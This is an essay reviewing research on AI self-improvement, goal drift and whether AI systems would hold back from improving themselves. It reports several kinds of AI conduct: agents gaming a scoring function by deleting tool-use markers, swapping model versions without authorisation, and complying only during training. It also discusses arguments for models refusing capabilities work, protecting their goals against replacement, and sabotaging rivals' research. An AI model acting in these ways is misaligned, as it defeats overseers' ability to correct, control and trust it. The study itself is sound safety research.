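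Zhang and colleagues' agents sometimes claimed to have used a tool, such as one that runs tests, when they had not. The researchers asked the system to fix this and scored versions with a function that checked their logs for markers of tool use. One version got a perfect score without fixing the problem. It removed the markers, despite an instruction not to, so the function could no longer detect false claims. The researchers discovered this by inspecting the changes, which is feasible for a few edits to readable code.

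### What a test can show about a goal

A failed test can be good evidence against a change, but a passed test is weaker evidence for it. If the old and new detectors agree on 10,000 images chosen at random, we can be 95% confident that they disagree on fewer than about 3 in 10,000 images of that kind. None of the images showed foil outlines, so the test gives almost no information about foil. The successor will also look for the object that takes the fewest resources to make and that its detector still counts, rather than choosing designs at random, so a rare exception can make up almost all of its output.

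Good performance alone doesn't reveal what an agent wants, so a tester has to find a situation in which different goals would lead to different actions. For example, if a coding agent might want either working code or just high scores, the tester could give it a chance to disable the scoring function. Even that may not work if the successor recognises the situation as a test.

Test results can also mislead whatever makes the next change. Pu, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Trustworthy Recursive Self-Improvement in the Era of Large Models*, report that scores used to accept updates can rise while correctness, measured independently, falls. They also describe an experiment by Roesner and Kohno on Hyperagents, a system in which one agent rewrites both a second agent and its own method of improvement. Roesner and Kohno gave it benchmark tasks that used self-signed security certificates, which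 software can't verify in the usual way. In response, the first agent added a permanent instruction telling the second to skip certificate checks. Later versions inherited the instruction and wrote insecure code for harmless tasks, even after further rounds of improvement on a clean benchmark.

In this small example, an early error persisted through later improvements because the clean benchmark gave the system no reason to remove the instruction. The error involved a security habit rather than a final goal. Pu and colleagues argue that when a system revises how it improves itself, people also need to reassess the tests and safeguards that govern later updates.

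Testing is the most practical method while a system is still very weak, because the system can run tests itself or people can run them on it. But a weak system, like the paperclip maker, is bad at thinking of cases that would expose a mistake, so it would be better for people or a more capable trusted system to choose the test cases.

### Two gates, and the ability to keep learning

A test becomes less reliable if the system can keep changing itself until it passes. In *On the Statistical Limits of Self-Improving Agents*, Wang, Dorchen and Jin (2025) study this problem mathematically and show that changes can each look beneficial yet together leave the system unable to learn reliably from data.

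In one of their examples, a system sorts points on a line into two classes using the sign of a polynomial. A polynomial of degree d has d + 1 adjustable coefficients and can produce any labelling of d + 1 different points. A polynomial of degree 19 can therefore fit 20 labelled points perfectly, even if someone assigned the labels by tossing a coin. A system that raises the degree whenever this improves the fit will improve its score, but a perfect score on those 20 points is no evidence that it will classify the next one correctly.

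Wang and colleagues prove that a self-modifying system keeps a general guarantee of learnability if and only if all the predictors it could ever reach, taken together, have a finite VC dimension. The guarantee is that, for any given accuracy, some fixed number of examples is enough, whatever process produces the data. VC dimension measures the capacity of a family of predictors as the size of the largest set of points that the family can label in every possible way.

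The words "taken together" matter because a system that can use only one fixed predictor at a time has a VC dimension of zero at each step, but it can still end up fitting anything if it can keep replacing that predictor without restriction.

They call the conflict between immediate gains and later learning the "utility-learning tension". Their proof that self-improvement can destroy learnability uses a utility function with a somewhat artificial bonus for greater capacity. But without a cap on capacity, a system could also cross the boundary because extra capacity improves its score.

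Their remedy is to accept a change only if it passes two gates:

- Validation: the new version's error on a separate set of data must be lower than the old version's by at least 2ε + τ. Here ε is the most by which measured and true error are likely to differ, and τ is the smallest real improvement worth accepting.
- Capacity: all the predictors available to the new version must belong to a fixed family whose VC dimension is at most K.

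Suppose the old version has a measured error of 20%, ε is 2 percentage points and τ is 1. The new version must then have a measured error of 15% or less. In the worst case, the old version's true error is 18% and the new version's is 17%, which is still an improvement of 1 point. If the true error starts at 20% and cannot go below 5%, the system can accept at most 15 changes. With high probability, every one is a real improvement.

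The system can reuse the same validation data for all these changes, provided that nobody used the data to choose the family, K or the thresholds. Ignoring constant factors, it needs about 140,000 examples to get ε down to 2 points with 99% confidence if K is 50, and about 12.5 million if K is 5,000. Large neural networks often do much better than such worst-case guarantees, as Wang and colleagues acknowledge, so a strict cap could rule out many useful changes.

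The gates protect the system's accuracy but not its goal. The outline detector would fail the validation gate if it were only faster, because the gate requires it to be more accurate. But if it also made fewer mistakes on ordinary factory images, it could pass both gates and still accept foil. The guarantee assumes that future data come from the same source as the validation data, which stops being true when the successor starts making foil outlines.

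A system with a reason to bypass the gates would also have a reason to weaken them. Wang and colleagues therefore require that the gates stay fixed, that something outside the system enforce them, or that every change to them pass an equivalent check. They don't claim to have solved the resulting problem of how to secure whatever protects the gates.

The rule may still help people correct a system. *Agentic Safety is an Epistemic Property, Not a Behavioral One* (2026) applies the same result to safety training, which also relies on a system generalising from a limited number of corrections. Suppose engineers show the paperclip maker 500 foil outlines, each labelled "not a paperclip". A system with unlimited capacity could memorise all 500 and still count the next outline as a paperclip. A cap on capacity would make it more likely to learn that foil outlines are not paperclips.

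A weak system could apply the two gates, since each requires only a comparison with a fixed number. People would have to supply the validation data, calculate a trustworthy limit on capacity and keep the system from altering either gate. Wang and colleagues report no experiments, so it is unclear how well this would work in practice. They also mostly analyse one type of change at a time. A system that changed its tools, memory and architecture together would need a limit on what these could do in combination.

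### Metagoals

In *Metagoals Endowing Self-Modifying AGI Systems with Goal Stability or Moderated Goal Evolution* (2024), Goertzel doubts that fixed gates would hold once a system reached human level. He expects the system's adaptable parts to find ways around the fixed ones, and thinks the system might persuade or bribe others to change the parts it couldn't change itself. He would instead give the system a "metagoal", an aim of its own to manage its goals carefully.

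One kind of metagoal aims at a stable goal. At regular intervals, the system compares the latest change in its goal with the one before, and tries to make each change smaller than the last by a fixed factor:

d(G_next, G_now) < c × d(G_now, G_previous)

Here G is the system's goal at each time, d measures the distance between two goals, and c is a number below 1. In the earlier example of a goal that moved 8 units and then half as far each time, c was 0.5 and the total was 16 units. With c at 0.9, the limit would be 80 units. Because c is below 1, the metagoal allows the largest changes at the beginning, when a system is probably worst at judging them. A designer worried about early errors would also need to limit the size of the first change.

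Goertzel bases this on the contraction mapping theorem, which says that if a process brings any two starting points closer together by a fixed factor, repeating it leads every starting point to the same end. His argument that a self-modifying system would behave this way is only a sketch, and it seems to have a gap. If one system started with a paperclip goal and another with a staple goal, the metagoal would make each goal settle through ever smaller changes, but the two goals might never get any closer to each other.

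A second kind of metagoal lets the goal keep changing at a controlled pace. In one version, the goal can change by at most k over each interval. This would suit a system whose original goal has become impossible or no longer fits the world. But the total change has no limit. With k equal to 1 unit a year, the goal could move 100 units in a century without breaking the rule.

Goertzel imagines a system that searches through possible changes, perhaps by simulating altered copies of itself, and rejects those that would make its behaviour unstable. He expects this search to need far more computing power than early systems are likely to have. The system would also have a reason to stay simple enough to understand, because the search is useless if the system can't predict what a change will do.

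The metagoal and the measure of distance can also change, as long as they change gradually. This makes the system more flexible, but it then has to use its current measure to check a proposed replacement. A small flaw in the current measure could therefore help a measure with a larger flaw pass the check.

Goertzel lists seven ways the argument for stability could fail, including that the system might put too little effort into the metagoal, rare events might cause large jumps, or later modifications might gradually work around it. Even if all goes well, he expects random influences to keep the goal fluctuating slightly. He also suggests combining metagoals, so that a system falls back on a stable goal when it is too uncertain to manage gradual change. If its survival or growth seemed impossible under either metagoal, it might set both aside and modify itself more freely. People relying on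 its goal might well want it to keep to its metagoals in such a crisis.

He guesses that the step-by-step version would often not be very difficult for a system of human-level intelligence, but a weaker one might struggle to measure the distance between two goals. If the paperclip maker compared its old and new detectors by their answers on factory images, it would measure a distance of zero and so would not limit the change.

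## Whether a system would hold back from improving itself

A system that can't reliably check a change to itself could decline to make it. Most people who worry about AI risk expect the opposite. In *Won't AIs fix their own flaws as they get smarter?*, Yudkowsky and Soares predict that AIs able to improve themselves probably will, since greater intelligence helps with almost any aim. In *AI Will Not Want to Self-Improve* (2024), the legal scholar Peter Salib argues that most such systems would have good reason not to. He thinks a more capable successor would threaten the system that built it, just as advanced AI threatens people.

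### Salib's argument

The usual case for worrying about advanced AI combines the orthogonality and instrumental convergence theses with the claim that it is hard to make a capable system share its maker's goal. Salib points out that none of these premises requires the maker to be human. Suppose a paperclip-making AI builds a more capable system to collect steel. The new system starts dismantling the computers the first AI runs on, and fights back when the first AI tries to disable it.

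The paperclip maker could try to avoid this by giving the successor a copy of its own objective function, the rule that rewarded it in training. But if that rule rewards a system only for paperclips it makes itself, the successor will care only about its own paperclips, and the two will compete for steel.

It could instead tie both systems to a single objective function, so that their rewards can't diverge. Salib thinks this would fail too, because a system may never have adopted its objective function as its goal. In training, a system can learn to pursue something that merely accompanied the intended result, which researchers call goal misgeneralisation. He cites an experiment in which an AI earned reward for opening chests with keys. During training there were always more chests than keys, so it learned to collect every key. When researchers gave it twice as many keys as chests, it still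 collected every key before opening the last chest.

Similarly, the paperclip maker may have learned to value bending metal into the shape of a paperclip. A successor trained on the same objective function might discover that casting is faster and learn to value casting instead. The successor would make more paperclips, but the original system, which values bending, would see it as a dangerous failure. The original also couldn't easily copy the value it places on bending into the successor, because it would first have to find that goal among billions of weights that nobody knows how to interpret.

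Salib first posted *AI Will Not Want to Self-Improve* in May 2023. Some readers objected that improving oneself is different from building another system, and he replied on the Alignment Forum that he had updated the full draft to address this. The 2024 version covers a system that retrains its own weights. The retraining could turn a system that values bending into one that values casting, and the changed system would not want to change back. LawAI has since republished the paper, still dated May 2024.

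### What the argument needs

For a system to hold back for Salib's reasons, and for this to prevent the improvement, several things have to be true:

- The system has a lasting goal and cares whether its successors share it.
- The improvements available to it could change that goal.
- It recognises this danger by the time it can improve itself.
- It can't yet ensure that an improved version would keep its goal.
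- It has more to lose by going ahead than by waiting.
- Nobody else makes the improvement anyway.

Salib concentrates on the order in which a system acquires three abilities: recognising the risk, improving itself, and aligning an improved version with its own goal. He rates the danger to people from each order as follows, before considering how likely each one is:

| Order of abilities | What the system does | Danger |
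|---|---|---|
| Recognises risk, improves itself, aligns | Waits until it has solved alignment | Low |
| Recognises risk, aligns, improves itself | Waits until it can do both | Low |
| Improves itself, recognises risk, aligns | Starts improving, then stops until it has solved alignment | Moderate |
| Any order with alignment before risk recognition | Improves itself as soon as it can, without pausing | High |

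He considers the order in the top row by far the most likely. To recognise the risk, a system only has to understand that it has goals and that a more capable system might have different ones. To improve itself deliberately, he argues, it must also be an expert in machine learning. Alignment is harder still, because there seem to be many more ways to build a capable system than to build one that is also aligned. Most people can follow the argument for AI risk, few can advance the state of the art in AI, and nobody has solved alignment. GPT-4 could also explain the risk, but did not seem very good at machine-learning research.

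Salib adds that some of the dangerous orders would be reassuring if they were likely. If alignment were easier than improving AI, people ought to solve it very soon, since they can already improve AI. This assumes that alignment is about equally hard for people and AI systems, but a system whose only goal is to bend metal might be able to pass that goal on much more easily than people could pass on theirs.

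He therefore predicts that progress will plateau once AI systems can do cognitive work about as well as an average person, at least if the systems have any say. People would then have a chance to solve alignment first, but the system would not be safe, because it would be protecting its own goal. It would reject a successor that was kinder to people just as readily as one that preferred casting, and once it could align successors with itself, it would have no reason to wait. In a podcast interview, *Peter Salib on AI Self-Improvement* (Rozenshtein, Salib and Patja, 2024), he acknowledged that a system slightly smarter than people might solve alignment before they do.

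### Improvements that leave the goal alone

A system could become more capable without retraining by running the same weights on a faster processor, which would give the same answers sooner. Salib grants that better hardware is a relatively low-risk improvement, but says a system might have to build a semiconductor factory to get it, which people could notice. He also suggests that speed alone might change what a system cares about. For example, an emulated human brain running at very high speed would find it hard to deal with objects in the slow physical world, and would approach problems very differently.

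These replies are not very convincing. A system with money could rent faster chips, and a change in how it approaches problems need not change its final goal. A paperclip maker that thought a thousand times faster might spend more time designing machines and less time watching them, but still have the goal of making paperclips. It is less clear how much more capable a system could become through hardware alone.

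A system could also make exact copies of itself. Salib thinks the copies might compete, because training usually rewards a system for what it does itself, so a system that makes paperclips might learn to value only the ones it makes. Large groups of copies could also behave in ways that none of them was aiming for, as companies and governments sometimes do. But if the system learns to value the total number of paperclips, whoever makes them, its copies have a reason to help one another. The danger from copying therefore depends heavily on what training teaches the system to value.

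### Aligning a close relative

Even when an improvement puts its goal at risk, a system may find alignment easier than people do. The forum user truepath asks why an AI would not fear its own improved versions. One answer in that discussion is that alignment is probably much easier when a system extends its own abilities than when it builds a new kind of mind from scratch.

In *AIs should also refuse to work on capabilities research*, Manheim urges AI systems not to help build more capable ones, and a commenter on the essay offers a reason to think this is right. When the first AI that matches top human researchers appears, the best known method for building such a system will be the one that built it. People have to find a training method that produces the goal they chose, while the system can start from variations on a method that has already produced its goal once. *If anyone builds it,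 everyone will plausibly be fine* similarly suggests that an AI could begin with a slightly more capable successor and align it with the same method people used on the AI itself.

The training recipe could help a system even if it had failed by the developers' standards. The developers wanted paperclips and got a system that values bending, but similar training might produce another system that values bending, as the first one wants. However, the successor also has to be more capable, and its extra ability might let it discover casting.

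Small steps would reduce this problem, and their gains can compound. Suppose each step raises capability by 10% and has a 1% chance of changing the goal. After 50 steps, the system would be about 117 times as capable, with about a 60% chance of having kept its goal. Many systems would presumably accept that risk, so they wouldn't need to solve alignment completely before starting.

### The cost of waiting

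A large enough gain can justify a large chance of losing the goal, as the earlier calculation of acceptable risk showed. A system that accepts this reasoning needs another reason to hold back, such as expecting to be able to make the same improvement more safely later.

Suppose an improvement would multiply what the system can achieve by G. If the system makes it now, it has a probability p of losing its goal. If it waits until it has solved alignment, that risk disappears, but there is a probability q that someone replaces it first. If we count a lost goal and replacement as equally worthless, and ignore other costs of delay, the two options are worth

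Now: G × (1 − p)

Later: G × (1 − q)

The system should wait only if its chance of being replaced (q) is less than its chance of losing its goal (p), however large the improvement is. If it has a 40% chance of losing its goal, for example, it should wait if its chance of being replaced is 20%, but go ahead if that chance is 70%.

For present systems, q may be close to 1. Manheim points out that developers discard each model when a better one is ready, so a model that works on more capable AI is helping to build its own replacement. He takes this as a reason for the model to refuse. But if refusing won't save the model, the model may do better to gamble on a successor that shares some of its goals. A commenter adds that an AI might expect that if it refuses, another company's AI will do the work. Developers also favour systems that do productive research, which puts pressure on those systems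 to believe that current alignment techniques are good enough.

Salib thinks AI systems might escape such races more easily than people can. There may be only a few systems at first, exact copies might be able to predict one another, and systems that aren't copies could reveal their plans by showing their code. AI systems might even stop people from building more capable AI by corrupting researchers' data or adding bugs to the researchers' programs.

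But showing code helps only if other systems can understand it, which Salib admits may be difficult. A system that could read a rival's goals from its weights would probably also be close to checking its own successors, which would reduce its need for an agreement. The agreement would also have to include every system that could break it. If 20 systems each independently had a 95% chance of holding back, the chance that all of them would do so would be about 36%.

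Commenters on Manheim's essay describe tabletop exercises in which people played AI systems. In one, several misaligned AIs refused to improve themselves rapidly because they did not think they could control the result. In another, an American AI refused to work on capabilities until people it trusted were in charge, but was willing to sabotage China's progress. These games show that players find such caution plausible, but they are very weak evidence about what an AI would do.

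### Able to change itself but not to judge the change

If Salib is right about the order of abilities, there is a range of capability in which a system can improve itself but can't ensure that the result will keep its goal. He expects a system in this range to recognise this and stop improving itself. The early-error thesis also requires such a range, but under that thesis the system would make some of the changes anyway. The disagreement is therefore about whether the system would recognise the danger in time.

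Salib's claim that a system would hold back from improving itself assumes that it must understand its own goals before it can improve. This seems wrong for a system following instructions. To speed up a training program, it has to understand the program but doesn't have to think about its own goals. Salib calls such tools a serious danger but sets them aside because he is discussing systems that improve themselves to achieve their own goals. In the interview with Rozenshtein and colleagues, he also noted that a model could contribute to its successor by writing text for it to train on, without being an elite computer scientist. Improvement could therefore begin before a system has the understanding that is supposed to make it cautious. Even a system that understands the danger in general might miss it in a particular case, as the paperclip maker did with its outline detector.

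The range would be empty only if every system able to make a change that might alter its goal could already reliably predict whether it would. This could happen in two ways. Learning to make a change might always bring the ability to predict its effects, but that is much less plausible for training a replacement than for editing a short routine, because a system can start a training run with a few commands. Alternatively, developers might withhold each means of self-modification until the system could judge the results, and they would have to keep doing this as the system improved. Either way, the system would have to use its judgement on every change, even those that looked routine.

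A system could limit itself to changes it can prove safe, though it would then miss most improvements. It would do this only if its goals extended to what happens after the change. A system whose only goal is to finish today's task might recognize that a change is risky and make it anyway, because its successor's goals won't affect that task.

### Who makes the decision

An AI's reluctance may matter little if its developers decide when to improve it. According to Transformer's *Can we ever trust AI to watch over itself?*, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind all claim that their most advanced models have already contributed to their own development. Salib's prediction of a plateau is about what AI systems would choose, so continued progress under human direction would not refute it. It would mean the systems' preferences did not determine the pace.

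Manheim concedes that refusal may not change anything, because companies can try again until a system complies, or punish it for refusing. One commenter suggests that a company could also stop a system from deliberately doing poor research by using control techniques, which are meant to get useful work out of untrusted systems. Another doubts that companies would listen if an automated researcher told them to pause, since its best arguments might be hard for people to follow and the companies would badly want to continue. Competition strengthens that motive, because a company that stops can't make its rivals stop too.

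Manheim was asked whether developers could train these refusals away. He replies that it would not be so easy if the system could tell training from real work, because it might learn to comply only in training. Developers might then mistake a reluctant system for a willing one. A commenter imagines a model that expects to be replaced and secretly tries to give the next model its own goal. It would build the successor as ordered, but the successor might not have the goal its developers chose.

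## What has been observed in AI systems that change themselves or train successors

As of late 2026, people still decide when to build a new AI model and what it should do, but existing models do much of the work, including writing code, running experiments and producing training data. In *When AI builds itself* (June 2026), the AI developer Anthropic reported that its Claude models wrote more than 80% of the code it merged in May 2026, up from low single digits before February 2025. In September, Anthropic reported that Claude "led" 26% of its AI research and development work in August, up from under 1% in February.

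These figures come from Anthropic, which notes that its own models produced the ratings behind the second one and that people supervised the work Claude led. The first figure is also weak evidence of who makes the decisions, because a person can choose a project and then have Claude write every line of it.

*When AI builds itself* also warns that misalignment, a mismatch between what a model pursues and what its developers intended, could compound across generations. For example, a slightly misaligned model might write training data or tests for its successor, which could inherit the misalignment and then help build the next model.

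Researchers have built small systems with more control over their own improvement. Pu and colleagues describe SICA, a coding agent that rewrites its own code, prompts and tools, much like the Darwin Gödel Machine. Over 15 self-edits, its score on 50 software problems rose from 17% to a peak of 53%. Revised versions wrote the later edits, but people chose the problems used to measure success and set the rule for selecting which version to build on.

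If such a system starts to behave differently, it may have chosen to change something about itself, training may have changed it without its choosing, or it may have lost track of an instruction that is still in its context. The outgrowing and early-error theses are mainly about changes that a system chooses, but most of the evidence so far is about the other two causes.

### Losing track of an instruction

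Arike, Donoway and colleagues (2025), in *Technical Report*, put four language models in charge of a simulated investment fund. Each agent's system prompt, the standing instructions at the start of the conversation, set its goal as either maximising profits or minimising the carbon emissions of the companies it invested in. Stocks that suited one goal did not suit the other. For 30 simulated quarters, the agents received news stories and emails that favoured the opposite goal, but no direct instruction to switch.

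The researchers measured drift by comparing each run with one that had no such pressure. If an agent put 80% of its available money into suitable stocks without the pressure and 60% with it, its drift score was 0.2 out of a possible 1.

When the prompt simply stated the goal, agents told to cut emissions scored between 0.25 and 0.37, and those told to maximise profits scored between 0.51 and 0.93. The more capable models, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-4o, drifted furthest from the profit goal. It looks a little as if they outgrew that goal and replaced it with a worthier one.

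But agents also drifted the other way, from cutting emissions to making money. Telling them that the assigned goal was their "one and only goal" almost eliminated drift in both directions. The messages worked best when they appealed to helpfulness, harmlessness or honesty, which developers try to instil through training. An agent that followed such a message may have been acting on an aim it already had, as theories of mixed goals would suggest. Arike and colleagues could not tell whether the models preferred one goal or the messages on one side were simply more persuasive.

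A second experiment tested for early signs that an instrumental goal could turn into a final one. The agent first had to maximise profits as a step towards cutting emissions, then switch to cutting emissions once it had met a set target. GPT-4o mini drifted substantially after only 16 quarters of pursuing profit. Claude 3.5 Sonnet never bought the wrong stocks after the switch, even when the first phase lasted 64 quarters and filled more than 90,000 tokens (words or parts of words). In the hardest tests, it sometimes failed to sell all the high-emission stocks it already held. Across the four models, failing to sell old stocks was a bigger problem than buying the wrong new ones.

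The agents seem to have drifted because they copied the pattern of their past behaviour, though most of the correlations behind this explanation were not statistically significant. Distance from the original instruction seems to explain little of the drift, because most of it disappeared when the researchers replaced the first phase with a single message of the same length that repeated one token. When they instead kept the incoming messages but replaced the agent's own replies with random text, drift increased with the number of such replies.

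An agent that keeps buying profitable stocks because its record is full of such purchases may be acting out of habit, without having adopted profit as a final goal. However, when the researchers asked GPT-4o mini what its goal was at the end of the test that combined goal switching with outside pressure, it usually gave one that matched the competing goal. An outside observer would find it hard to distinguish this from a real change of goal.

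### Inheriting a weaker model's mistake

In *Inherited Goal Drift*, Menon, Saebo and colleagues (2026) repeated the investment test with newer models, including GPT-5.1, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Qwen3-235B. All the newer models kept to the profit goal for 30 quarters under pressure, apart from minor fluctuations. This is mild evidence against the idea that models drop assigned goals as they become more capable. But developers had also trained these models differently, so the experiment can't isolate the effect of capability.

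Some newer models did worse when they took over from a weaker one. GPT-4o mini ran a fund for 30 quarters and drifted away from its assigned goal of making a profit. A newer model then managed the fund for 10 quarters with the whole record in its context. Qwen3-235B and the standard version of Gemini 2.5 Flash generally moved even more money into the wrong stocks, though neither had drifted when working alone. Only GPT-5.1 and GPT-5-mini consistently returned to the assigned goal.

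A harder version required the fund to minimise emissions for 32 quarters and then switch to profit. GPT-4o mini ran the fund through the emissions phase and the first 10 quarters after the switch, then handed it over to a newer model. Of the newer models, only GPT-5.1 reliably corrected the whole portfolio within another 10 quarters. Most of the others recognised the right goal and invested new money accordingly, but didn't sell the unsuitable stocks they had inherited.

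This is one of the closest parallels so far to the early-error thesis, since a weak system makes a mistake and a more capable successor carries it on. But the successor had the correct goal written in its instructions and could have used it to find the mistake. The paperclip maker's successor had no such standard, because the altered detector determined what it counted as a paperclip. The experiment shows that errors can pass from weaker models to stronger ones through a shared record, but not that a stronger model would defend them.

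Menon and colleagues also changed the system prompt halfway through a run, from maximising profits to minimising emissions. Qwen3-235B and the standard version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 consistently kept maximising profits. The version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 that reasons at length before acting usually switched, as did the GPT and Gemini models. The researchers couldn't tell whether the models that kept the old goal had failed to notice the change or had chosen to disregard it, so this behaviour may not have been an attempt to protect that goal.

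How often a model followed its system prompt in a simpler test did not reliably predict whether it would inherit drift. When the system prompt and a user's message gave contradictory goals, Qwen3-235B followed the system prompt more often than any model except GPT-5.1 and GPT-5-mini, yet it was among those that inherited drift. A developer who had tested only how it handled conflicting instructions could easily have overestimated its stability.

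Menon and colleagues ran similar tests in a simulated emergency room and found that the effect of an inherited record depended heavily on the setting. The agent's assigned goal was to put insured patients first, but patient deaths and messages from the administration gave it reasons to put the sickest first. If an agent changed its priorities in such a test, its choices alone would not show whether it was losing track of its instructions or acting on a concern for patients that it had learned in training.

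### Agents that change their own memory and tools

An agent can make lasting changes to itself without altering its weights by saving notes or writing tools for later use. In *Your Agent May Misevolve*, Shao, Ren and colleagues (2025) tested whether such changes, made to improve performance, also make agents less safe.

In one experiment, a coding agent built on the model Qwen3-Coder-480B worked through three rounds of software problems and saved summaries of useful strategies. Its refusal rate for malicious code requests fell from 99.4% before it had the summaries to 54.4% with them, and the share of requests on which it produced working harmful code rose from 0.6% to 20.6%. Telling the agent to treat the summaries as references instead of rules raised the refusal rate to 66.9%.

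Another agent handled simulated customer-service requests for 100 rounds and saved a record of what had worked. Its behaviour on test questions stayed stable at first, then abruptly became much less safe at round 60. The logs showed that it had recently granted an unreasonable refund and received a high rating. It had then started to treat refunds as a way to get high ratings. In this small example, the agent drew a lesson from experience without foreseeing what the lesson would lead it to do.

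The researchers then wrote 40 cases in which an agent's memory contained past successes that would be a bad guide to the present request. Models including GPT-5, Claude 4 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Pro repeated the previously successful behaviour against the interests of the user or the company in more than 60% of cases. In one case, a medical agent reassured a user with a gunshot wound and suggested deep breathing. None of the models made an unsafe choice without the memories. Because the researchers wrote the cases to expose this weakness, the 60% figure doesn't measure how often agents would behave this way in ordinary use.

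Tools that agents wrote for themselves had similar problems. Eight models each received 25 pairs of tasks. The first task in a pair was harmless, such as unpacking a compressed file, and the agent could save the tool it wrote. The second task required a similar tool, but security mattered, for example because the compressed file might contain a path designed to reach sensitive system files. On average, the agents behaved unsafely in 65.5% of cases, either because the saved tool was flawed or because they used a sound tool carelessly. Like the paperclip maker's outline detector, the flawed tools worked in the situation they were written for but failed in a different one.

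Agents were also poor at judging tools made by others. Shao and colleagues hid malicious code in popular software projects and asked agents to turn the projects into tools. The most cautious model, Qwen3-235B, refused only 7.28% of the time. When the researchers told it to assess each project's safety first, it refused 69.0% of the time. So the model could often recognise the danger but didn't look for it unless prompted. Yudkowsky's falling refrigerator example involved the same problem. Even when told to check, the model missed about three in ten malicious projects, so reminders would not be enough.

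A change can also look harmless to a person reviewing it. Shao and colleagues used an automatic search to reorganise how several calls to a language model worked together on programming tasks. After 20 rounds, the best arrangement produced three answers and combined them into one. The system's refusal rate for malicious requests fell from 36.3% to 5.6%. The step that chose among the answers tended to favour the most detailed one, which for a malicious request could also be the most harmful.

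Pu and colleagues discuss SEABench, a benchmark that compares personal assistants that adapt over time with ones that do not. Adaptations that helped with one task were linked to later safety and privacy failures. In Zhao and others' experiment with a web-browsing agent, memories of completed tasks made the agent more likely to take unsafe actions, while memories of refusals made it safer but also led it to refuse legitimate requests.

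These results support part of the early-error thesis, since they show present-day agents making changes whose effects they did not foresee. But the agents decided only what to write in a note or a tool, while the researchers' software determined that they would save notes and when they would retrieve them. Nobody asked the agents whether a change would alter their goals, so the experiments don't show whether they would have rejected the changes if they had understood them. A saved lesson about refunds is also much easier to delete than an altered final goal, and none of these experiments shows an agent resisting the removal of such a lesson.

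### Changes made by training

Shao and colleagues also examined Absolute-Zero, a training method in which a model invents programming tasks for itself and learns by solving them. The resulting models were less safe than the originals on every test the researchers ran. When the researchers trained two of the smaller models for 200 steps and tested them every 10 steps, safety declined gradually, although the training material contained nothing explicitly harmful. Further safety training raised one model's rate of safe answers from 59.5% to 62.75%, but did not fully reverse the decline.

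A computer-using agent called SEAgent initially refused harmful instructions and avoided links to phishing websites. After training on tasks it chose based on its own failures, it carried out such instructions and clicked on such links.

A model that chooses its own training data has some influence over what it becomes, but these methods don't require it to predict or approve the change to its weights. The loss of safety also occurs outside self-training. Pu and colleagues cite an experiment by Qi and others in which ordinary training on harmless data made GPT-3.5 Turbo and Llama-2-7B more likely to comply with harmful requests after a single pass through the data. A system that improved itself by retraining would have to predict side effects in areas the training data didn't cover, whether or not it chose that data.

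There is also limited evidence that faults can grow when models learn from model-written text. Pu and colleagues describe a study of political bias in which Llama-3.1-8B went through three rounds of training on news. The bias grew more when the training text came from a model than when it came from real sources. This fits Anthropic's warning about compounding, but three rounds with one small model do not show what would happen over many generations of a frontier system.

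Agents that train other models may also introduce faults through their own choices. PostTrainBench tests how well AI agents can carry out the later stages of a model's training with limited computing power. According to Pu and colleagues, researchers running it observed contaminated data and agents swapping one saved version of a model for another without authorisation. An agent that makes such a swap is choosing the successor, but it could be doing so to get a higher score rather than to change the successor's goals.

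### Traits passed on through numbers

A model's output can carry traits that a reader would not notice. *Subliminal Learning* (2025), by Cloud and colleagues, first reported this effect in an experiment with a "teacher" and a "student" model:

1. The researchers tell the teacher that it loves a certain animal, such as cats.
2. The teacher continues sequences of numbers, and a filter removes any output that contains anything else.
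3. The student trains on the numbers without ever seeing the instruction about cats.
4. The researchers ask the student to name its favourite animal.

Student models trained on the output of a teacher model that favored cats often became more likely to say "cat" themselves. Cloud and colleagues reliably found this effect in GPT-4o and the GPT-4.1 models, and for a few animals in the smaller model Qwen2.5-7B. If the effect were general, a system that used its own output to train a successor could pass on traits that neither it nor its developers had detected.

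*Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (Nief, Fu and colleagues, 2026) challenges this interpretation. LoRA is a training method that saves computing resources by leaving the original weights unchanged and training a small addition to them. The "rank" of this addition determines how much it can learn. In models whose weights are public, Nief and colleagues found that the effect was strongest at intermediate ranks and disappeared when they trained all the weights. It did not appear in Llama 3.1.

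The transfer of a preference from teacher to student also depended heavily on the prompt. In one experiment, researchers trained a Qwen student on numbers from a teacher model with a preference for wolves, using a system prompt that called the student ChatGPT. Tested with the same prompt, the student mentioned wolves in 97.9% of its answers, compared with 13.0% with no system prompt and 0.9% with Qwen's usual prompt. In students trained with Qwen's usual prompt, switching off the learned addition at the word "Qwen" removed or greatly weakened the effect.

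These results suggest that subliminal learning is a fragile way to pass a goal from one model to another, at least in the open models tested. They do not explain the results for the GPT models, because OpenAI doesn't disclose how its training service works. They also show that tests of a successor can miss a preference it has picked up. An engineer who tested the student that preferred wolves only with Qwen's usual prompt would have concluded that it had no such preference.

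The experiment doesn't directly test either thesis, because neither the teacher nor the student chose to pass anything on. It is mainly relevant to systems that build a replacement. Nief and colleagues also suggest that people could deliberately hide signals in training data. A model might try the same thing to pass its goal to its successor, but this would be unreliable because the effect depends on the prompt and training method.

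### Measuring drift over repeated revisions

Sahoo, Chadha and colleagues (2026), in *SAHOO*, propose a way to monitor drift while a system improves itself. They had the language model Qwen3-8B work on 189 tasks, divided equally between programming, mathematics and answering questions truthfully. The model revised its answer to each task for up to 20 cycles, using feedback on the previous attempt. After each cycle, the researchers calculated a Goal Drift Index:

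GDI = 0.38 × semantic + 0.29 × distributional + 0.21 × structural + 0.12 × lexical

The semantic term measures how far the answer's meaning has moved from the first attempt. The distributional term compares the spread of recent answers with the original spread. The structural and lexical terms measure changes in layout and vocabulary. The researchers used a small set of labelled examples to choose the weights and a warning threshold of 0.44.

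| Task | Quality at the start | Quality at the end | Average drift |
|---|---|---|---|
| Programming | 0.672 | 0.795 | 0.320 |
| Mathematics | 0.689 | 0.805 | 0.330 |
| Truthful answers | 0.678 | 0.704 | 0.354 |

The programming and mathematics answers contained no violations of the researchers' rules, while the attempts at truthful answers contained 170, more than half of them fabrications. Sahoo and colleagues conclude that it is possible to improve a system repeatedly while keeping it aligned.

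This conclusion goes well beyond the experiment. The paper calls the result of each cycle an improved model, but each cycle only gives the model a new prompt to revise its answers, without retraining the weights. The index also measures changes in text, which don't reliably indicate changes in goals. If the model replaced a faulty five-line program with a correct ten-line one, the structural term would register a large change even though the model's goal was the same. If a paperclip maker changed "wire" to "foil" in a long plan, the index would hardly move, even if the edit reflected a change in its goal.

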